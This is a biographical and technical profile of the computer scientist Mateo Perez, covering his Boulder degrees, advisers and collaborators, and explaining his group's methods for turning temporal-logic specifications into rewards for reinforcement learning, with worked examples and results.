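# Mateo Perez: education, research and career

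## Education, advisers and collaborators

Mateo Perez is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. He received his doctorate from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2025. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists him as a founder of Cartpole, a company that builds training tasks for AI models. His research combines RL with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove whether a system meets its requirements. Nearly all of it concerns how to state in a formal language what an agent should do and have an algorithm turn that statement into the reward. His ORCID identifier, a researcher registry number that distinguishes him from other people with the same name, is 0000-0003-4220-3212.

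### The trouble with hand-written rewards

An RL agent learns what its task is only through numerical rewards, which somebody has to choose. Doing this by hand is "often tedious and error-prone", Kazemi, Perez and colleagues write in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026). The same six people opened an earlier paper, *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with much the same complaint.

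A toy example illustrates the complaint. A delivery robot works in a corridor of four cells in a row: A, 1, 2 and B, with a staircase leading down from cell 2. The robot should serve both ends for as long as it runs and never take the stairs. At each step it tries to move and succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL problem. An MDP has states (here the cells and the stairs), actions (left, right, down), and probabilities of moving between states that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The term model-free RL, which recurs in the titles of Perez's papers, means that the agent learns a policy from experience without first estimating the transition probabilities.

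Suppose a hand-written reward gives the robot one point each time it drives into A or B and subtracts 100 for the stairs. This reward is wrong, though it looks reasonable, because the agent that learns best never visits B. Patrolling the whole corridor takes three successful moves per point, which averages 0.9/3 = 0.3 points a step over a long run. Shuttling between A and cell 1 takes only two, which averages 0.45 points a step.

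We could reward the robot only when it reaches the end opposite the one it last visited, but that reward would depend on where the robot has been as well as where it is, and the plain MDP records only where it is. Such rewards are called "non-Markovian", and *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that many learning objectives need them. The policy also needs the robot's history. In cell 1 the robot must turn right if it is going to B and left if it is going to A, so no rule that fixes one action per cell can produce the patrol.

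Perez and his co-authors treat this the way a programmer treats machine code: write the requirement in a higher-level language and let a program compile it. A formal specification is a requirement on behaviour written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The language in most of the examples is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events over time. Its operator G means "always" and F means "at some point from now on". With a, b and s standing for "the robot is at A", "at B" and "on the stairs", the robot's whole task is

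G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬s.

The first part requires that there is always another visit to A ahead, which means visiting A infinitely often. The second requires the same for B, and the third requires always avoiding the stairs.

An omega-regular objective is a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. Every LTL formula expresses one, but some omega-regular objectives can't be expressed in LTL, which is why Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) call them a superset of LTL in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. A textbook example of an objective outside LTL is "a holds at every second step, whatever happens in between", which a two-state automaton can check.

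The automaton that does the checking is usually a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Three states are enough for the robot:

- In "waiting for A", the automaton stays put until the robot reaches A, then moves to "waiting for B".
- In "waiting for B", it stays put until the robot reaches B, then returns to "waiting for A". This return is the accepting transition.
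- If the robot ever takes the stairs, the automaton drops into a dead state, which it cannot leave and which has no accepting transitions.

A patrolling robot triggers the accepting transition again and again, but a robot that shuttles between A and cell 1 leaves the automaton in "waiting for B" forever.

Running the MDP and the automaton side by side gives the product MDP, whose state also records progress on the specification, the memory that the hand-made patch lacked. Its states are pairs such as (cell 1, waiting for B). One fixed action per state is now enough, such as moving right in (cell 1, waiting for B) and left in (cell 1, waiting for A).

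Let P(π) be the probability that a run under policy π meets the specification. For the patrol, P is 1, because slips delay the robot but, with probability 1, never stop it permanently. For the shuttle, P is 0. A reward translation is an automatic rule that turns a specification into rewards, and it is faithful if maximising the reward also maximises P. The hand-written reward above fails this test because the policy with the highest reward has P = 0, while the patrol has P = 1. Perez's first papers, from 2018 and 2019, are about finding a faithful translation.

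Faithfulness ties the reward to the specification, but a person still has to write the specification. If that person leaves out G ¬s, even a perfectly faithful reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the corridor to the stairs, except that falling would make it miss visits. The case for the method is that one line of logic is easier to read and check than a table of numbers whose side effects appear only after training. That seems clearly right for the robot, but the method helps much less with tasks that people struggle to put into logic.

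### Degrees and thesis

Perez joined this line of work at its start, as an undergraduate. Ashutosh Trivedi, a computer science professor at Boulder, lists him on his group's page, *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, as a bachelor's-level researcher from summer 2018 to spring 2020, advised jointly with Trivedi's colleague Fabio Somenzi. By the autumn of 2018 Perez had written a preprint with five others, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It came out in 2019 at TACAS, a leading conference on verification tools, and a workshop paper by the same six people followed that year.

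Trivedi also lists Perez among the six members of "Love Bugs", a self-driving-car team that Trivedi and Somenzi advised in Boulder's department of electrical, computer and energy engineering. Students in that department finish their degree with a year-long project of this sort, according to CU Boulder's *2020 Senior Design Projects* (2020). This suggests that Perez's first degree was in engineering, but no public record confirms its subject or date.

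Perez's doctorate is in computer science. The department's programme for its ceremony on 10 May 2025, CU Boulder's *Graduate Recognition Ceremony 2025* (2025), lists him among the new doctors and gives his thesis title as "Formal Languages and Automata for Reinforcement Learning". Trivedi gives the same title and year.

*Curriculum Vitae* (Somenzi, 2025), dated 2 February, lists Perez as a current doctoral student with the topic "Logic Specifications for Reinforcement Learning". On 5 May, five days before the ceremony, Perez and his co-founder wrote in a launch post for their company Jazzberry on Y Combinator's site (Y Combinator, 2025) that he had completed his PhD. If both were accurate on those dates, he finished between February and early May. The February bound is less certain because the CV may have been out of date.

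It is less clear when he enrolled. Autumn 2020 would fit, because his time as an undergraduate researcher ended that spring. In April 2021 CUPLV, Boulder's programming languages and verification group, announced a paper and listed him as one of the group's own authors. Neither fact proves the date.

A thesis record would normally settle this. Taylor Dohmen, another of Trivedi's doctoral students, has one in CU Scholar, the university's repository. *Regular Transformations In Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, 2024) lists all five committee members, including Trivedi and Somenzi. Web searches found no such record for Perez, though his thesis may well be in the repository or in the commercial database ProQuest without showing up in a search engine. For now, his committee, his defence date and which of his papers went into the thesis are unknown.

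The ceremony programme lists only Trivedi as Perez's adviser, although it lists two advisers for several other students. Somenzi describes the supervision as shared. The programme may omit him simply because he belongs to the engineering department and Perez graduated from computer science. Trivedi and Somenzi both co-authored every published paper by Perez on their publication lists, so it makes sense to treat both as advisers for the research.

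### The two advisers

Somenzi brought expertise in automata to the group. He took his engineering doctorate in Turin in 1980 with a thesis on generating tests for circuits, spent most of the 1980s working on computer-aided chip design at SGS-Thomson Microelectronics, and has taught at Boulder since 1989. For most of that time he worked on hardware verification. In 2000 he and Roderick Bloem published "Efficient Büchi Automata from LTL Formulae", which is listed under *Fabio Somenzi* in dblp, a large online bibliography of computer science. Translating LTL formulas into Büchi automata is the first half of the pipeline in the robot example, but no one in this group connected it to RL until 2018. Somenzi lists 19 students whose doctoral theses he advised, the latest from 2014. In February 2025 Perez was his only current doctoral student.

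Trivedi's interests are broader. His group works on RL with formal guarantees, language models whose reasoning a person can audit, fairness and legal compliance in software (tax preparation is a favourite example), and controllers for safety-critical machines. Before Perez arrived, Trivedi and Somenzi were already writing together about systems that switch between several modes of motion.

### Co-authors and counts

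Somenzi's CV lists 22 papers with Perez, not counting preprints. The dblp page for *Ashutosh Trivedi 0001* also lists 22, but it includes a 2026 journal article that came too late for the CV, and it has only the preprint of a 2023 article in an IEEE control journal that Somenzi counts as published. Together the two lists give 23 papers. Both would miss any paper Perez wrote with neither adviser, though there is no sign of one. In Jazzberry's *Launch HN*, a May 2025 post on the forum Hacker News, the founders credited Perez with "over 20 publications and 350 citations". The first figure agrees with the 22 papers published by then.

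All 23 have Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi as authors. The rest of the names fall into a few groups:

| Other co-authors | Published papers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn, Schewe, Wojtczak | 16 | 2019–2024 |
| Kazemi, Soudjani, Velasquez | 3 | 2022–2026 |
| Lavaei, Kazemi, Soudjani, Zamani | 1 | 2023 |
| Alur, Bastani, Jothimurugan | 1 | 2023 |
| Dohmen | 1 | 2024 |
| None | 1 | 2024 |

The core of the collaboration is a team of six, three from Boulder and three from Europe. The European members are Ernst Moritz Hahn, who worked at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 2023, and Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak, who were then at the University of Liverpool. The six wrote all seven papers that Perez published up to 2021. Researchers from the other groups appear as co-authors only from 2022.

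In 2022, Milad Kazemi and Sadegh Soudjani were at Newcastle University, and Alvaro Velasquez was at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. By the time of the 2026 article, Kazemi had moved to King's College London, Soudjani to the University of Birmingham and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and Velasquez to Boulder. Their papers with Perez deal mostly with rewards averaged over an endless run. Kazemi and Soudjani also co-wrote the 2023 control paper with Abolfazl Lavaei, its first author, and Majid Zamani, its last author and a member of the Boulder verification group.

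Perez's connection to Pennsylvania was a single paper, written with a group that had come to the same problem independently. Rajeev Alur supervised Kishor Jothimurugan's doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, and Osbert Bastani sat on the committee. The title of Jothimurugan's 2023 thesis, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, would suit Perez's thesis nearly as well. Dohmen, the co-author of a 2024 paper on RL with regular languages, was a fellow student and is now a research scientist at 3M.

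The group's publication venues changed along with its collaborators. All seven papers up to 2021 went to conferences and workshops on verification and formal methods. In 2022 the group began to publish at AI conferences as well, starting with AAMAS and NeurIPS, and four of the five papers from 2024 appeared at AI conferences. The group had earlier addressed mostly people who verify systems, but it was now also presenting its results to people who train agents. The change in venues doesn't show how many RL researchers adopted the methods.

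Some of the money came from the US National Science Foundation, through award 2009022 ($500,000, 2020–2024), on which Somenzi was co-principal investigator. The award's title, "Omega-Regular Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning", differs by one preposition from that of the 2019 TACAS paper, so the award in effect funded a continuation of that work. Somenzi also lists two small grants in the same area: $50,000 in 2019–2020 for learning to control safety-critical systems, and $20,000 in 2021 for bringing RL and formal requirements into programming courses. He does not say whom any of these grants supported. Some of the NSF money probably supported Perez, given the topic and the years, but this is a guess.

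It is hard to tell from outside how much of the work is Perez's own, because the authors nearly always sign in alphabetical order (Hahn, Perez, Schewe, Somenzi, Trivedi, Wojtczak), as is common in theoretical computer science. The control paper with Lavaei is the clear exception among the published ones. Perez is listed second in most of the papers, after a coauthor whose name begins with H or K. He is listed first in the 2024 paper he wrote with only his two advisers, but that order is also alphabetical. That paper is still the most likely to be work he led, since he was the only student on it.

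## Turning a specification into a reward

The delivery robot's automaton takes its accepting transition once per full round of the corridor. A reward of one point per accepting transition therefore works for the robot, because only full rounds earn points, but it does not work in general. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) give a counterexample with two routes in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. On the safe route, the agent takes an accepting transition at every second step for ever. On the risky route, it has a probability of, say, 0.9 of taking one at every step for ever, and otherwise it breaks the specification for good. The risky route averages 0.9 points a step and the safe route 0.5, so an agent that maximises reward takes the risky route, even though the safe route is certain to meet the specification.

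The sum of points depends on how often accepting transitions occur, but Büchi acceptance requires only that they keep occurring forever. The group needed a reward that does not depend on that frequency.

### The sink

Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the LTL formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which leaves no choice between next states once a run has taken an accepting transition.
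2. Form the product MDP.
3. Add one new state, the sink, and pick a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Every accepting transition now leads to the sink with probability 1−ζ and otherwise continues as before.
4. Pay a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and nothing for anything else, then run an ordinary RL algorithm.

A run that takes n accepting transitions avoids the sink with probability ζⁿ. If the run keeps taking accepting transitions forever, this probability shrinks to zero, so the run ends in the sink with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. If it takes only n, it fails the specification but still had a 1−ζⁿ chance of collecting the reward, which is the only source of error.

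Hahn and colleagues bound the error. Let p be the probability that a policy reaches the sink, P the probability that it meets the specification, and f the expected number of accepting transitions it takes before it settles into a set of states it never leaves. Then

P ≤ p ≤ P + (1−ζ)·f.

Their main theorem is that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink also maximises the chance of meeting the specification. The proof only has to compare policies that fix one action per product state. A finite product has finitely many of these, so there is a positive gap δ between the best P and the next best. Once (1−ζ)·f is smaller than δ for every such policy, undeserved credit is too small to close the gap.

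If some policy meets the specification with probability 1, every ζ works, because only such a policy reaches the sink with certainty.

### How close to 1?

Suppose an agent has two choices. With A, it meets the specification forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails without taking any accepting transitions. With B, it takes exactly 20 accepting transitions and then fails forever. A is better because B never meets the specification.

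The chance of reaching the sink is 0.9 for A at any ζ, and 1−ζ²⁰ for B. At ζ = 0.8, B's chance is 0.988, so it wrongly ranks above A, but at ζ = 0.99 its chance falls to 0.182 and A ranks higher. The two tie when ζ²⁰ = 0.1, at a threshold of about ζ = 0.891. The proof's condition is stricter. With δ = 0.9 and f = 20, it requires 1−ζ < 0.045, or ζ > 0.955.

Both calculations use the numbers 20 and 0.9, which describe an MDP that the learner does not know. If B took 2,000 accepting transitions before failing, the threshold would be about 0.9988, and the agent's early experience would not distinguish that B from a real success. The theorem guarantees that a good ζ exists but does not show how to find it without the model. The problem extends beyond the sink. Yang et al. (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a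 good policy after finitely many interactions unless the objective can be decided within a finite horizon.

Setting ζ extremely close to 1, the natural response, makes reward rare. A successful run takes an average of 1/(1−ζ) accepting transitions to reach the sink: 5 at ζ = 0.8, 100 at 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.9999. The patrolling robot needs about 6.7 steps per round, counting slips, so at ζ = 0.99 it would patrol for about 670 steps per reward. In an 80-step training episode, it would have roughly an 11% chance of receiving any reward.

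Hahn and colleagues tested the construction on 21 small models, with 3 to 122 states and automata of 1 to 25 states. They used Q-learning-style algorithms, which keep a table of estimated future reward for every action in every state. In all 21 cases, the learner's maximum probability was confirmed by a model checker, a program that computes the probability exactly from the full MDP. This is good evidence that the construction and the code are right, but weak evidence about the threshold, because the best probability is 1 in 19 of the models, where any ζ works in theory. In the other two it is 0.5 and 0.823.

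Another experiment tests the effect of ζ on a model called "deferred", which offers a single decision between two chains of states. The first chain is full of accepting transitions but ends where there are none, while the second has none on the way but ends where they recur forever. The second chain meets the specification with probability 1, so the learner should choose it at every ζ. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, however, Q-learning rated the two chains equal at low ζ, so the tool chose between them at random and met the specification half the time. The success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1 as ζ approached 1, but the estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. A learner with noisy estimates may therefore need a high ζ even where theory allows any value.

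### Why the automaton matters

The robot's automaton is deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one next state whatever the robot does. Deterministic Büchi automata are the easy case, but they can't express some omega-regular objectives. A standard example of such an objective is "eventually stay at A forever", or F G a.

Verification researchers traditionally avoided this problem by using deterministic Rabin automata, which have a richer acceptance condition made up of pairs, each with a bad set and a good set of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues, the first to try model-free RL on such objectives, turned this condition directly into rewards by choosing a pair, rewarding its good transitions and penalizing its bad ones.

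Hahn and colleagues showed that this can go wrong whatever reward values one chooses. In one example, an agent starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. The two neighbouring corners are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The agent can rest or move, but if it moves, chance decides which neighbouring cell it enters. It must end up staying in either goal without ever entering the forbidden corner. Moving once and then resting always works. But each Rabin pair covers only one goal, so an agent rewarded according to one pair moves on if it lands in the other goal, and may then enter the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, it succeeds with probability 2/3, whichever pair the designer picked.

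Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid the pairs by allowing a little nondeterminism. For F G a, the automaton has a waiting state, from which it may jump to a second state on any visit to A. In the second state, every further step at A is an accepting transition, and leaving A makes acceptance impossible. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action, so the agent can reach A first and then jump.

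Not every automaton with choices is safe to use this way. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices would succeed, even if picking it requires knowledge of the future, which an agent doesn't have. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) describe an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before it comes. If a fair coin picks the letters, the true probability of acceptance is 1, but an agent making the guesses succeeds with probability 0.

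They call an automaton "good for MDPs" if this loss never occurs, meaning that for every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of meeting the specification. Deterministic automata qualify, and so do limit-deterministic ones under mild conditions. The paper, published at TACAS in 2020, added a new class, "slim" automata, which have at most two possible next states at each step. Any good-for-MDPs automaton with a Büchi condition can replace the limit-deterministic one in the sink construction.

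The choice of automaton also affects how fast an agent learns, and a smaller one isn't always better. In one of their models, an agent learned the best policy with a slim automaton of 275 states. With a 7-state limit-deterministic automaton and the same training settings, it failed. The small automaton has more options at each choice, and early in training the agent picks among them at random. In another model, the agent must reach a point after which a count stays odd forever. A 3-state automaton lets the agent commit after a single odd number, which is usually too soon. The agent learned reliably with a 4-state automaton, which requires two odd numbers in a row.

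Hahn and colleagues also trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart under a temporal specification. They compared three automata for the same objective, including a hand-made "forgiving" one that lets the agent take back a wrong choice. The learning curves differed markedly, though each averages only three runs.

To see how often a general-purpose translator happens to produce a suitable automaton, the group ran 1,000 random LTL formulas through one called Spot. It produced deterministic automata for 315. The group could certify 115 of the other 685 as good for MDPs, about one in six, which is less than their description of the property as "quite frequent" suggests. Some of the remaining 570 may also qualify, because an automaton can be good for MDPs without passing the group's test. A user can always construct a suitable automaton instead, but in the worst case the time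 this takes grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Why nobody could repair the Rabin translation

The 2018 counterexamples showed that particular rewards fail but left open whether a cleverer rule would work. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) settled the question in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. They consider "memoryless" translations, in which the reward depends only on the automaton's current transition and some adjustable constants, which may depend on the MDP, as ζ does. They also assume that the learner's objective is convex, meaning that if two policies are both optimal, so is any random mixture of them. Discounted reward (where later rewards count for less) and average reward both have this property.

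A small case carries the argument. A robot in a central room must keep stepping into the left or the right room and coming back. The specification is that it eventually gives up one of the two side rooms. A Rabin automaton can check this with states that record only the current room, using one pair for each side. Now take two policies:

- "Always left" meets the specification with certainty, so a faithful reward must make it optimal.
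- "Always right" does too, and must be optimal as well.

By convexity, a robot that flips a coin each time is then also optimal. But with probability 1 it visits both rooms infinitely often, which violates the specification, so no memoryless reward on this automaton can be faithful.

In general, the theorem requires any union of accepting sets of recurring states to be accepting, and likewise for rejecting sets. Büchi conditions satisfy this, as do parity conditions, which rank states by priority, but Rabin conditions in general do not. The theorem also explains why the delivery robot needs memory. Under "visit A and B infinitely often", two rejecting sets can have an accepting union, because shuttling only near A or only near B fails, while a random mixture of the two can succeed.

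Despite this result, any specification can be turned into a reward by converting its Rabin automaton into a parity automaton, but the conversion may increase the number of states by a factorial factor. The result also assumes convexity, which the usual RL objectives all satisfy.

### Denser rewards

Rewards were still rare when ζ was near 1. A short note from January 2020, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020), kept the sink but gave one point for every accepting transition, whether or not it led to the sink. Each accepting transition ends in the sink with the same probability, 1−ζ, so the expected total is the old sink probability divided by 1−ζ. In the worked example at ζ = 0.99, A now averages 90 points and B averages 18.2, a hundred times their old scores.

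A second version removes the sink and gives a smaller reward for each successive accepting transition: 1, then ζ, then ζ², and so on. B again earns 18.2, now without any randomness. Bozkurt and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 2019 with two linked discount factors, which the note reduces to one. Both versions deliver reward earlier but rank policies exactly as the sink does, so the threshold is unchanged and B still beats A at ζ = 0.8.

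Whether earlier reward speeds up learning has to be tested by experiment. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, ATVA 2020) compared four schemes on 11 models. The search over training settings took 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of processor time. The times below, in seconds, are for the fastest settings where the learner's value estimate came within 5% of the maximum and the policy's true success probability came within 1% of the best possible.

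| Model (product states) | Sink reward | One point each time, with sink | Payments shrinking by ζ | One point each time, no sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid5x5 (75) | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge (192) | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windy (240) | 3.64 | 35.18 | 1.14 | 18.64 |
| windyStoch (260) | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |

The obvious improvement, giving a point each time while keeping the sink, performed badly. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it always updates from the highest of several noisy estimates, and with this scheme its estimates reached about 3.5 times the true value. Hahn and colleagues don't know whether other algorithms would overestimate as much.

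Shrinking rewards and the plain sink reward were about equally fast. The sink reward was faster on 7 of the 11 models, but shrinking rewards were much faster on windyStoch. Their difference in reliability seems more important. A user without the full model can choose settings only by the learner's own estimates. The fastest setting chosen that way gave a substandard policy on 6 of the 11 models under the sink reward, compared with 2 under shrinking rewards.

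### Mungojerrie

The group ran these comparisons in its own software, Mungojerrie, named after a cat in T. S. Eliot's *Old Possum's Book of Practical Cats*. A preprint, *Mungojerrie*, appeared in 2021, and Hahn, Perez and colleagues published the full account, also called *Mungojerrie*, at TACAS in 2023.

The user gives Mungojerrie a model and a requirement. The model is a finite MDP or a two-player game with chance events, written in the language of the model checker PRISM. The requirement is either an automaton in a standard file format or an LTL formula, which Mungojerrie passes to an external translator such as Spot. The user then picks a learning algorithm and a reward scheme. The reward schemes include the sink, its denser variants, the 2022 average-reward scheme of Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, and, for comparison, the unfaithful one-point-per-transition rule. During training, the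 software steps the model and the automaton together and gives the agent only states and rewards. It returns the learned policy and the table of estimated values.

To check the policy, Mungojerrie fixes the policy's actions in the product, which leaves a system where only chance determines what happens next. Its built-in model checker then computes the exact probability that a run of this system meets the specification. The checker can also compute the highest probability any policy could achieve, so the user can see how far the agent fell short.

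Hahn and colleagues demonstrate this with a gambler who starts with 5 units, bets on a fair coin and wants to reach 7. The gambler quits after falling to 1 unit a second time. The learned policy bets 2 units when holding 5, 3 when holding 3 and 1 when holding 6, so the gambler never falls to 1. It reaches 7 with probability 5/7, the highest possible even without the quitting rule.

The check needs the full transition probabilities, which a model-free learner doesn't need. This isn't a drawback for testing reward schemes, which is the tool's main purpose according to the *Mungojerrie* documentation. But the check can't certify a policy for a system whose probabilities nobody knows, or for one like the cart and pole, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

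## Sample guarantees and other kinds of objective

A deeper problem would remain even if the reward had no setting like ζ, because whether a run meets its specification can depend on events too rare to show up in training.

Suppose the delivery robot has two gears. The good gear never fails, but at each step in the faulty gear the robot has a probability p of rolling down the stairs. If it stays in the faulty gear forever, it eventually falls with probability 1, however small p is. The robot therefore satisfies "never take the stairs" with probability 1 in the good gear and probability 0 in the faulty gear. Yet if p is one in a million, a thousand trial steps in each gear will almost certainly look the same.

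Yang et al. turned this observation into a lower bound. Their proof compares two MDPs that differ only in which of two actions is the good one, as if somebody had swapped the robot's gears. Until the learner sees the rare event it can only guess, and in at least one of the two MDPs the guess is wrong at least half the time. After N steps, the probability that it has seen nothing is at least (1−p)^N. To keep the risk of a bad policy below δ, it therefore needs

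N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 160 steps at p = 0.01 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be any positive number, no N is enough for every MDP. The same argument covers every LTL formula that a fixed number of steps cannot settle. Rajeev Alur's group independently proved a weaker version at about the same time. When Yang et al. ran existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

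They also list ways around the result, including knowing more about the environment and changing what the formula means. Perez has worked on both.

### The PAC algorithm

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any error ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Yang et al. measure size by the number of states and actions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* adds another measure, the time the system takes to settle down.

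If a policy always takes the same action in a given product state, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time, T, is the smallest number of steps within which the run has visited every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1−ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all these policies. A run of that length very probably shows what the policy will do forever. In the example with two gears, T is about 3,000 steps when p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, because the faulty gear takes that long to cause a fall with 95% probability.

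The algorithm, called ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities, so it is not model-free like most of the group's methods. It works as follows:

1. Mark every pair of state and action as unknown, and pretend that trying an unknown pair is certain to meet the specification.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. Run the policy in the real system for T steps from the start and count where each action leads. Once a pair has k samples, replace the pretence with the observed frequencies.
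4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within T steps.

The pretence makes the agent explore, because unknown pairs look like the surest route to success. The threshold k has to be large enough to estimate each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of product states, since small errors can add up over |S| states and T steps. This makes k grow roughly as |S|²T²/ε². Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi prove that the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. They also prove that, with probability at least 1−2δ, the number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε below the best is at most about

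|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴,

where |A| is the number of actions and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which allows the number of samples to depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions but not on T. As p shrinks, T grows without limit. The algorithm also takes T as an input, so the user has to supply it, and the guarantee lapses if the value is too small. A user who knows only p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability, can fall back on a bound from the same paper:

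T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This can be far too pessimistic. In the paper's gridworld, which has 12 product states and a p_min of 0.2, it gives a T of about 22 billion steps, while the true T is 19.

Earlier PAC algorithms for LTL also required either the value of p_min, a list of which transitions are possible, or a simulator that can start from any state. T seems more reasonable to ask an engineer for, since the engineer may know roughly how long a system takes to settle. But the learner can't check the engineer's guess from its own data, as the example of the two gears shows.

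In the gridworld, the agent has to visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples for each of 48 pairs, and a run took about 40 minutes. The theorem then guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best, but every run that Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi observed returned an optimal policy. In a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k were usually enough. These results support the researchers' suspicion that the k in their theorem is larger than necessary.

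Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead bound regret, which is the sum over training episodes of the gap between the best possible probability of meeting the specification and the current policy's probability. After K episodes, their algorithm's regret is of order √K, so the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm needs p_min instead of T. It first learns which transitions are possible, then treats the task as avoiding dead ends and reaching states from which the agent can succeed forever.

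On a four-by-four gridworld, their algorithm converged much faster than ω-PAC. They think this is because it updates its policy after every episode, while ω-PAC updates only after k samples. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they gave it the list of possible transitions in advance. Their bound also contains the term p_min^|S|, so its constants can be as enormous as the worst-case T.

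### Discounted LTL

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) change the meaning of the formula instead. Each temporal operator gets a discount factor λ below 1, and a run gets a score between 0 and 1 rather than a pass or a fail. "Eventually reach A" scores λⁿ if the robot first reaches A at step n. "Never take the stairs" scores 1−λⁿ if it first takes them at step n, and 1 if it never does. At λ = 0.99, reaching A scores 0.90 at step 10 but only 0.37 at step 100.

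The distant future now hardly counts, so a small error in an estimated probability can't change the score much. Alur and colleagues prove that PAC learning is possible for this logic without any prior knowledge of the probabilities. The two gears illustrate the drawback. At λ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, the faulty gear has an expected score of about 0.9999, although the robot is certain to fall. That may be acceptable for a task with a deadline, but not for a ban on falling.

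Discounting also makes contradictory objectives meaningful. No run can both stay at A forever and eventually leave, but the discounted version gives each run the lower of its scores on the two goals. At λ = 0.99, the best policy stays for 69 steps and then leaves, which scores about 0.5. At λ = 0.999, it would stay for 693 steps, so the memory a policy needs grows with λ.

If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy can need infinite memory. Computing an optimal policy in this case was still an open problem in 2023, even for a known MDP. When all operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues show how to build a reward machine, a finite automaton that assigns rewards based on the run so far. An ordinary algorithm for discounted reward can then learn from those rewards.

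### Average reward

The average-reward work restricts the specifications and environments rather than changing the meaning of the logic. It first appeared at AAMAS in 2022, and Kazemi and colleagues published a much extended version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026.

Kazemi and colleagues argue that the usual methods fit endless tasks badly. Discounting favours early rewards over long-run behaviour. A discount factor very close to 1 reduces this bias but makes learning slow and unstable, and how close it has to be depends on the unknown environment. Earlier methods also train in episodes, periodically returning the agent to its starting state, which is easy with a simulated robot but often impossible with an industrial process. They therefore maximise the average reward per step over a single uninterrupted run.

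Their method covers absolute liveness specifications. A run that meets such a specification still meets it after any finite sequence is added to the beginning. "Visit A and B infinitely often" qualifies, as does "eventually stay at A forever". "Never take the stairs" doesn't, because one trip down the stairs breaks it, so the method covers the delivery robot's patrol but not its ban on stairs. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting F ("eventually") in front of any satisfiable formula produces an absolute liveness specification. For the stairs, though, this would only require the robot to eventually stop taking them, which is much weaker than a ban.

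The environment must also be communicating, meaning the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy. In such an MDP, the best probability of meeting an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1. This makes the simple rule of one point per accepting transition work, because no path can permanently violate the specification.

A remaining obstacle is that the product MDP may not be communicating even if the original MDP is. For example, an automaton for the specification "eventually stay at A forever, or eventually stay away from A forever" may commit to one of these options and be unable to switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state and earns a negative reward c. Accepting transitions still earn 1 and everything else earns 0.

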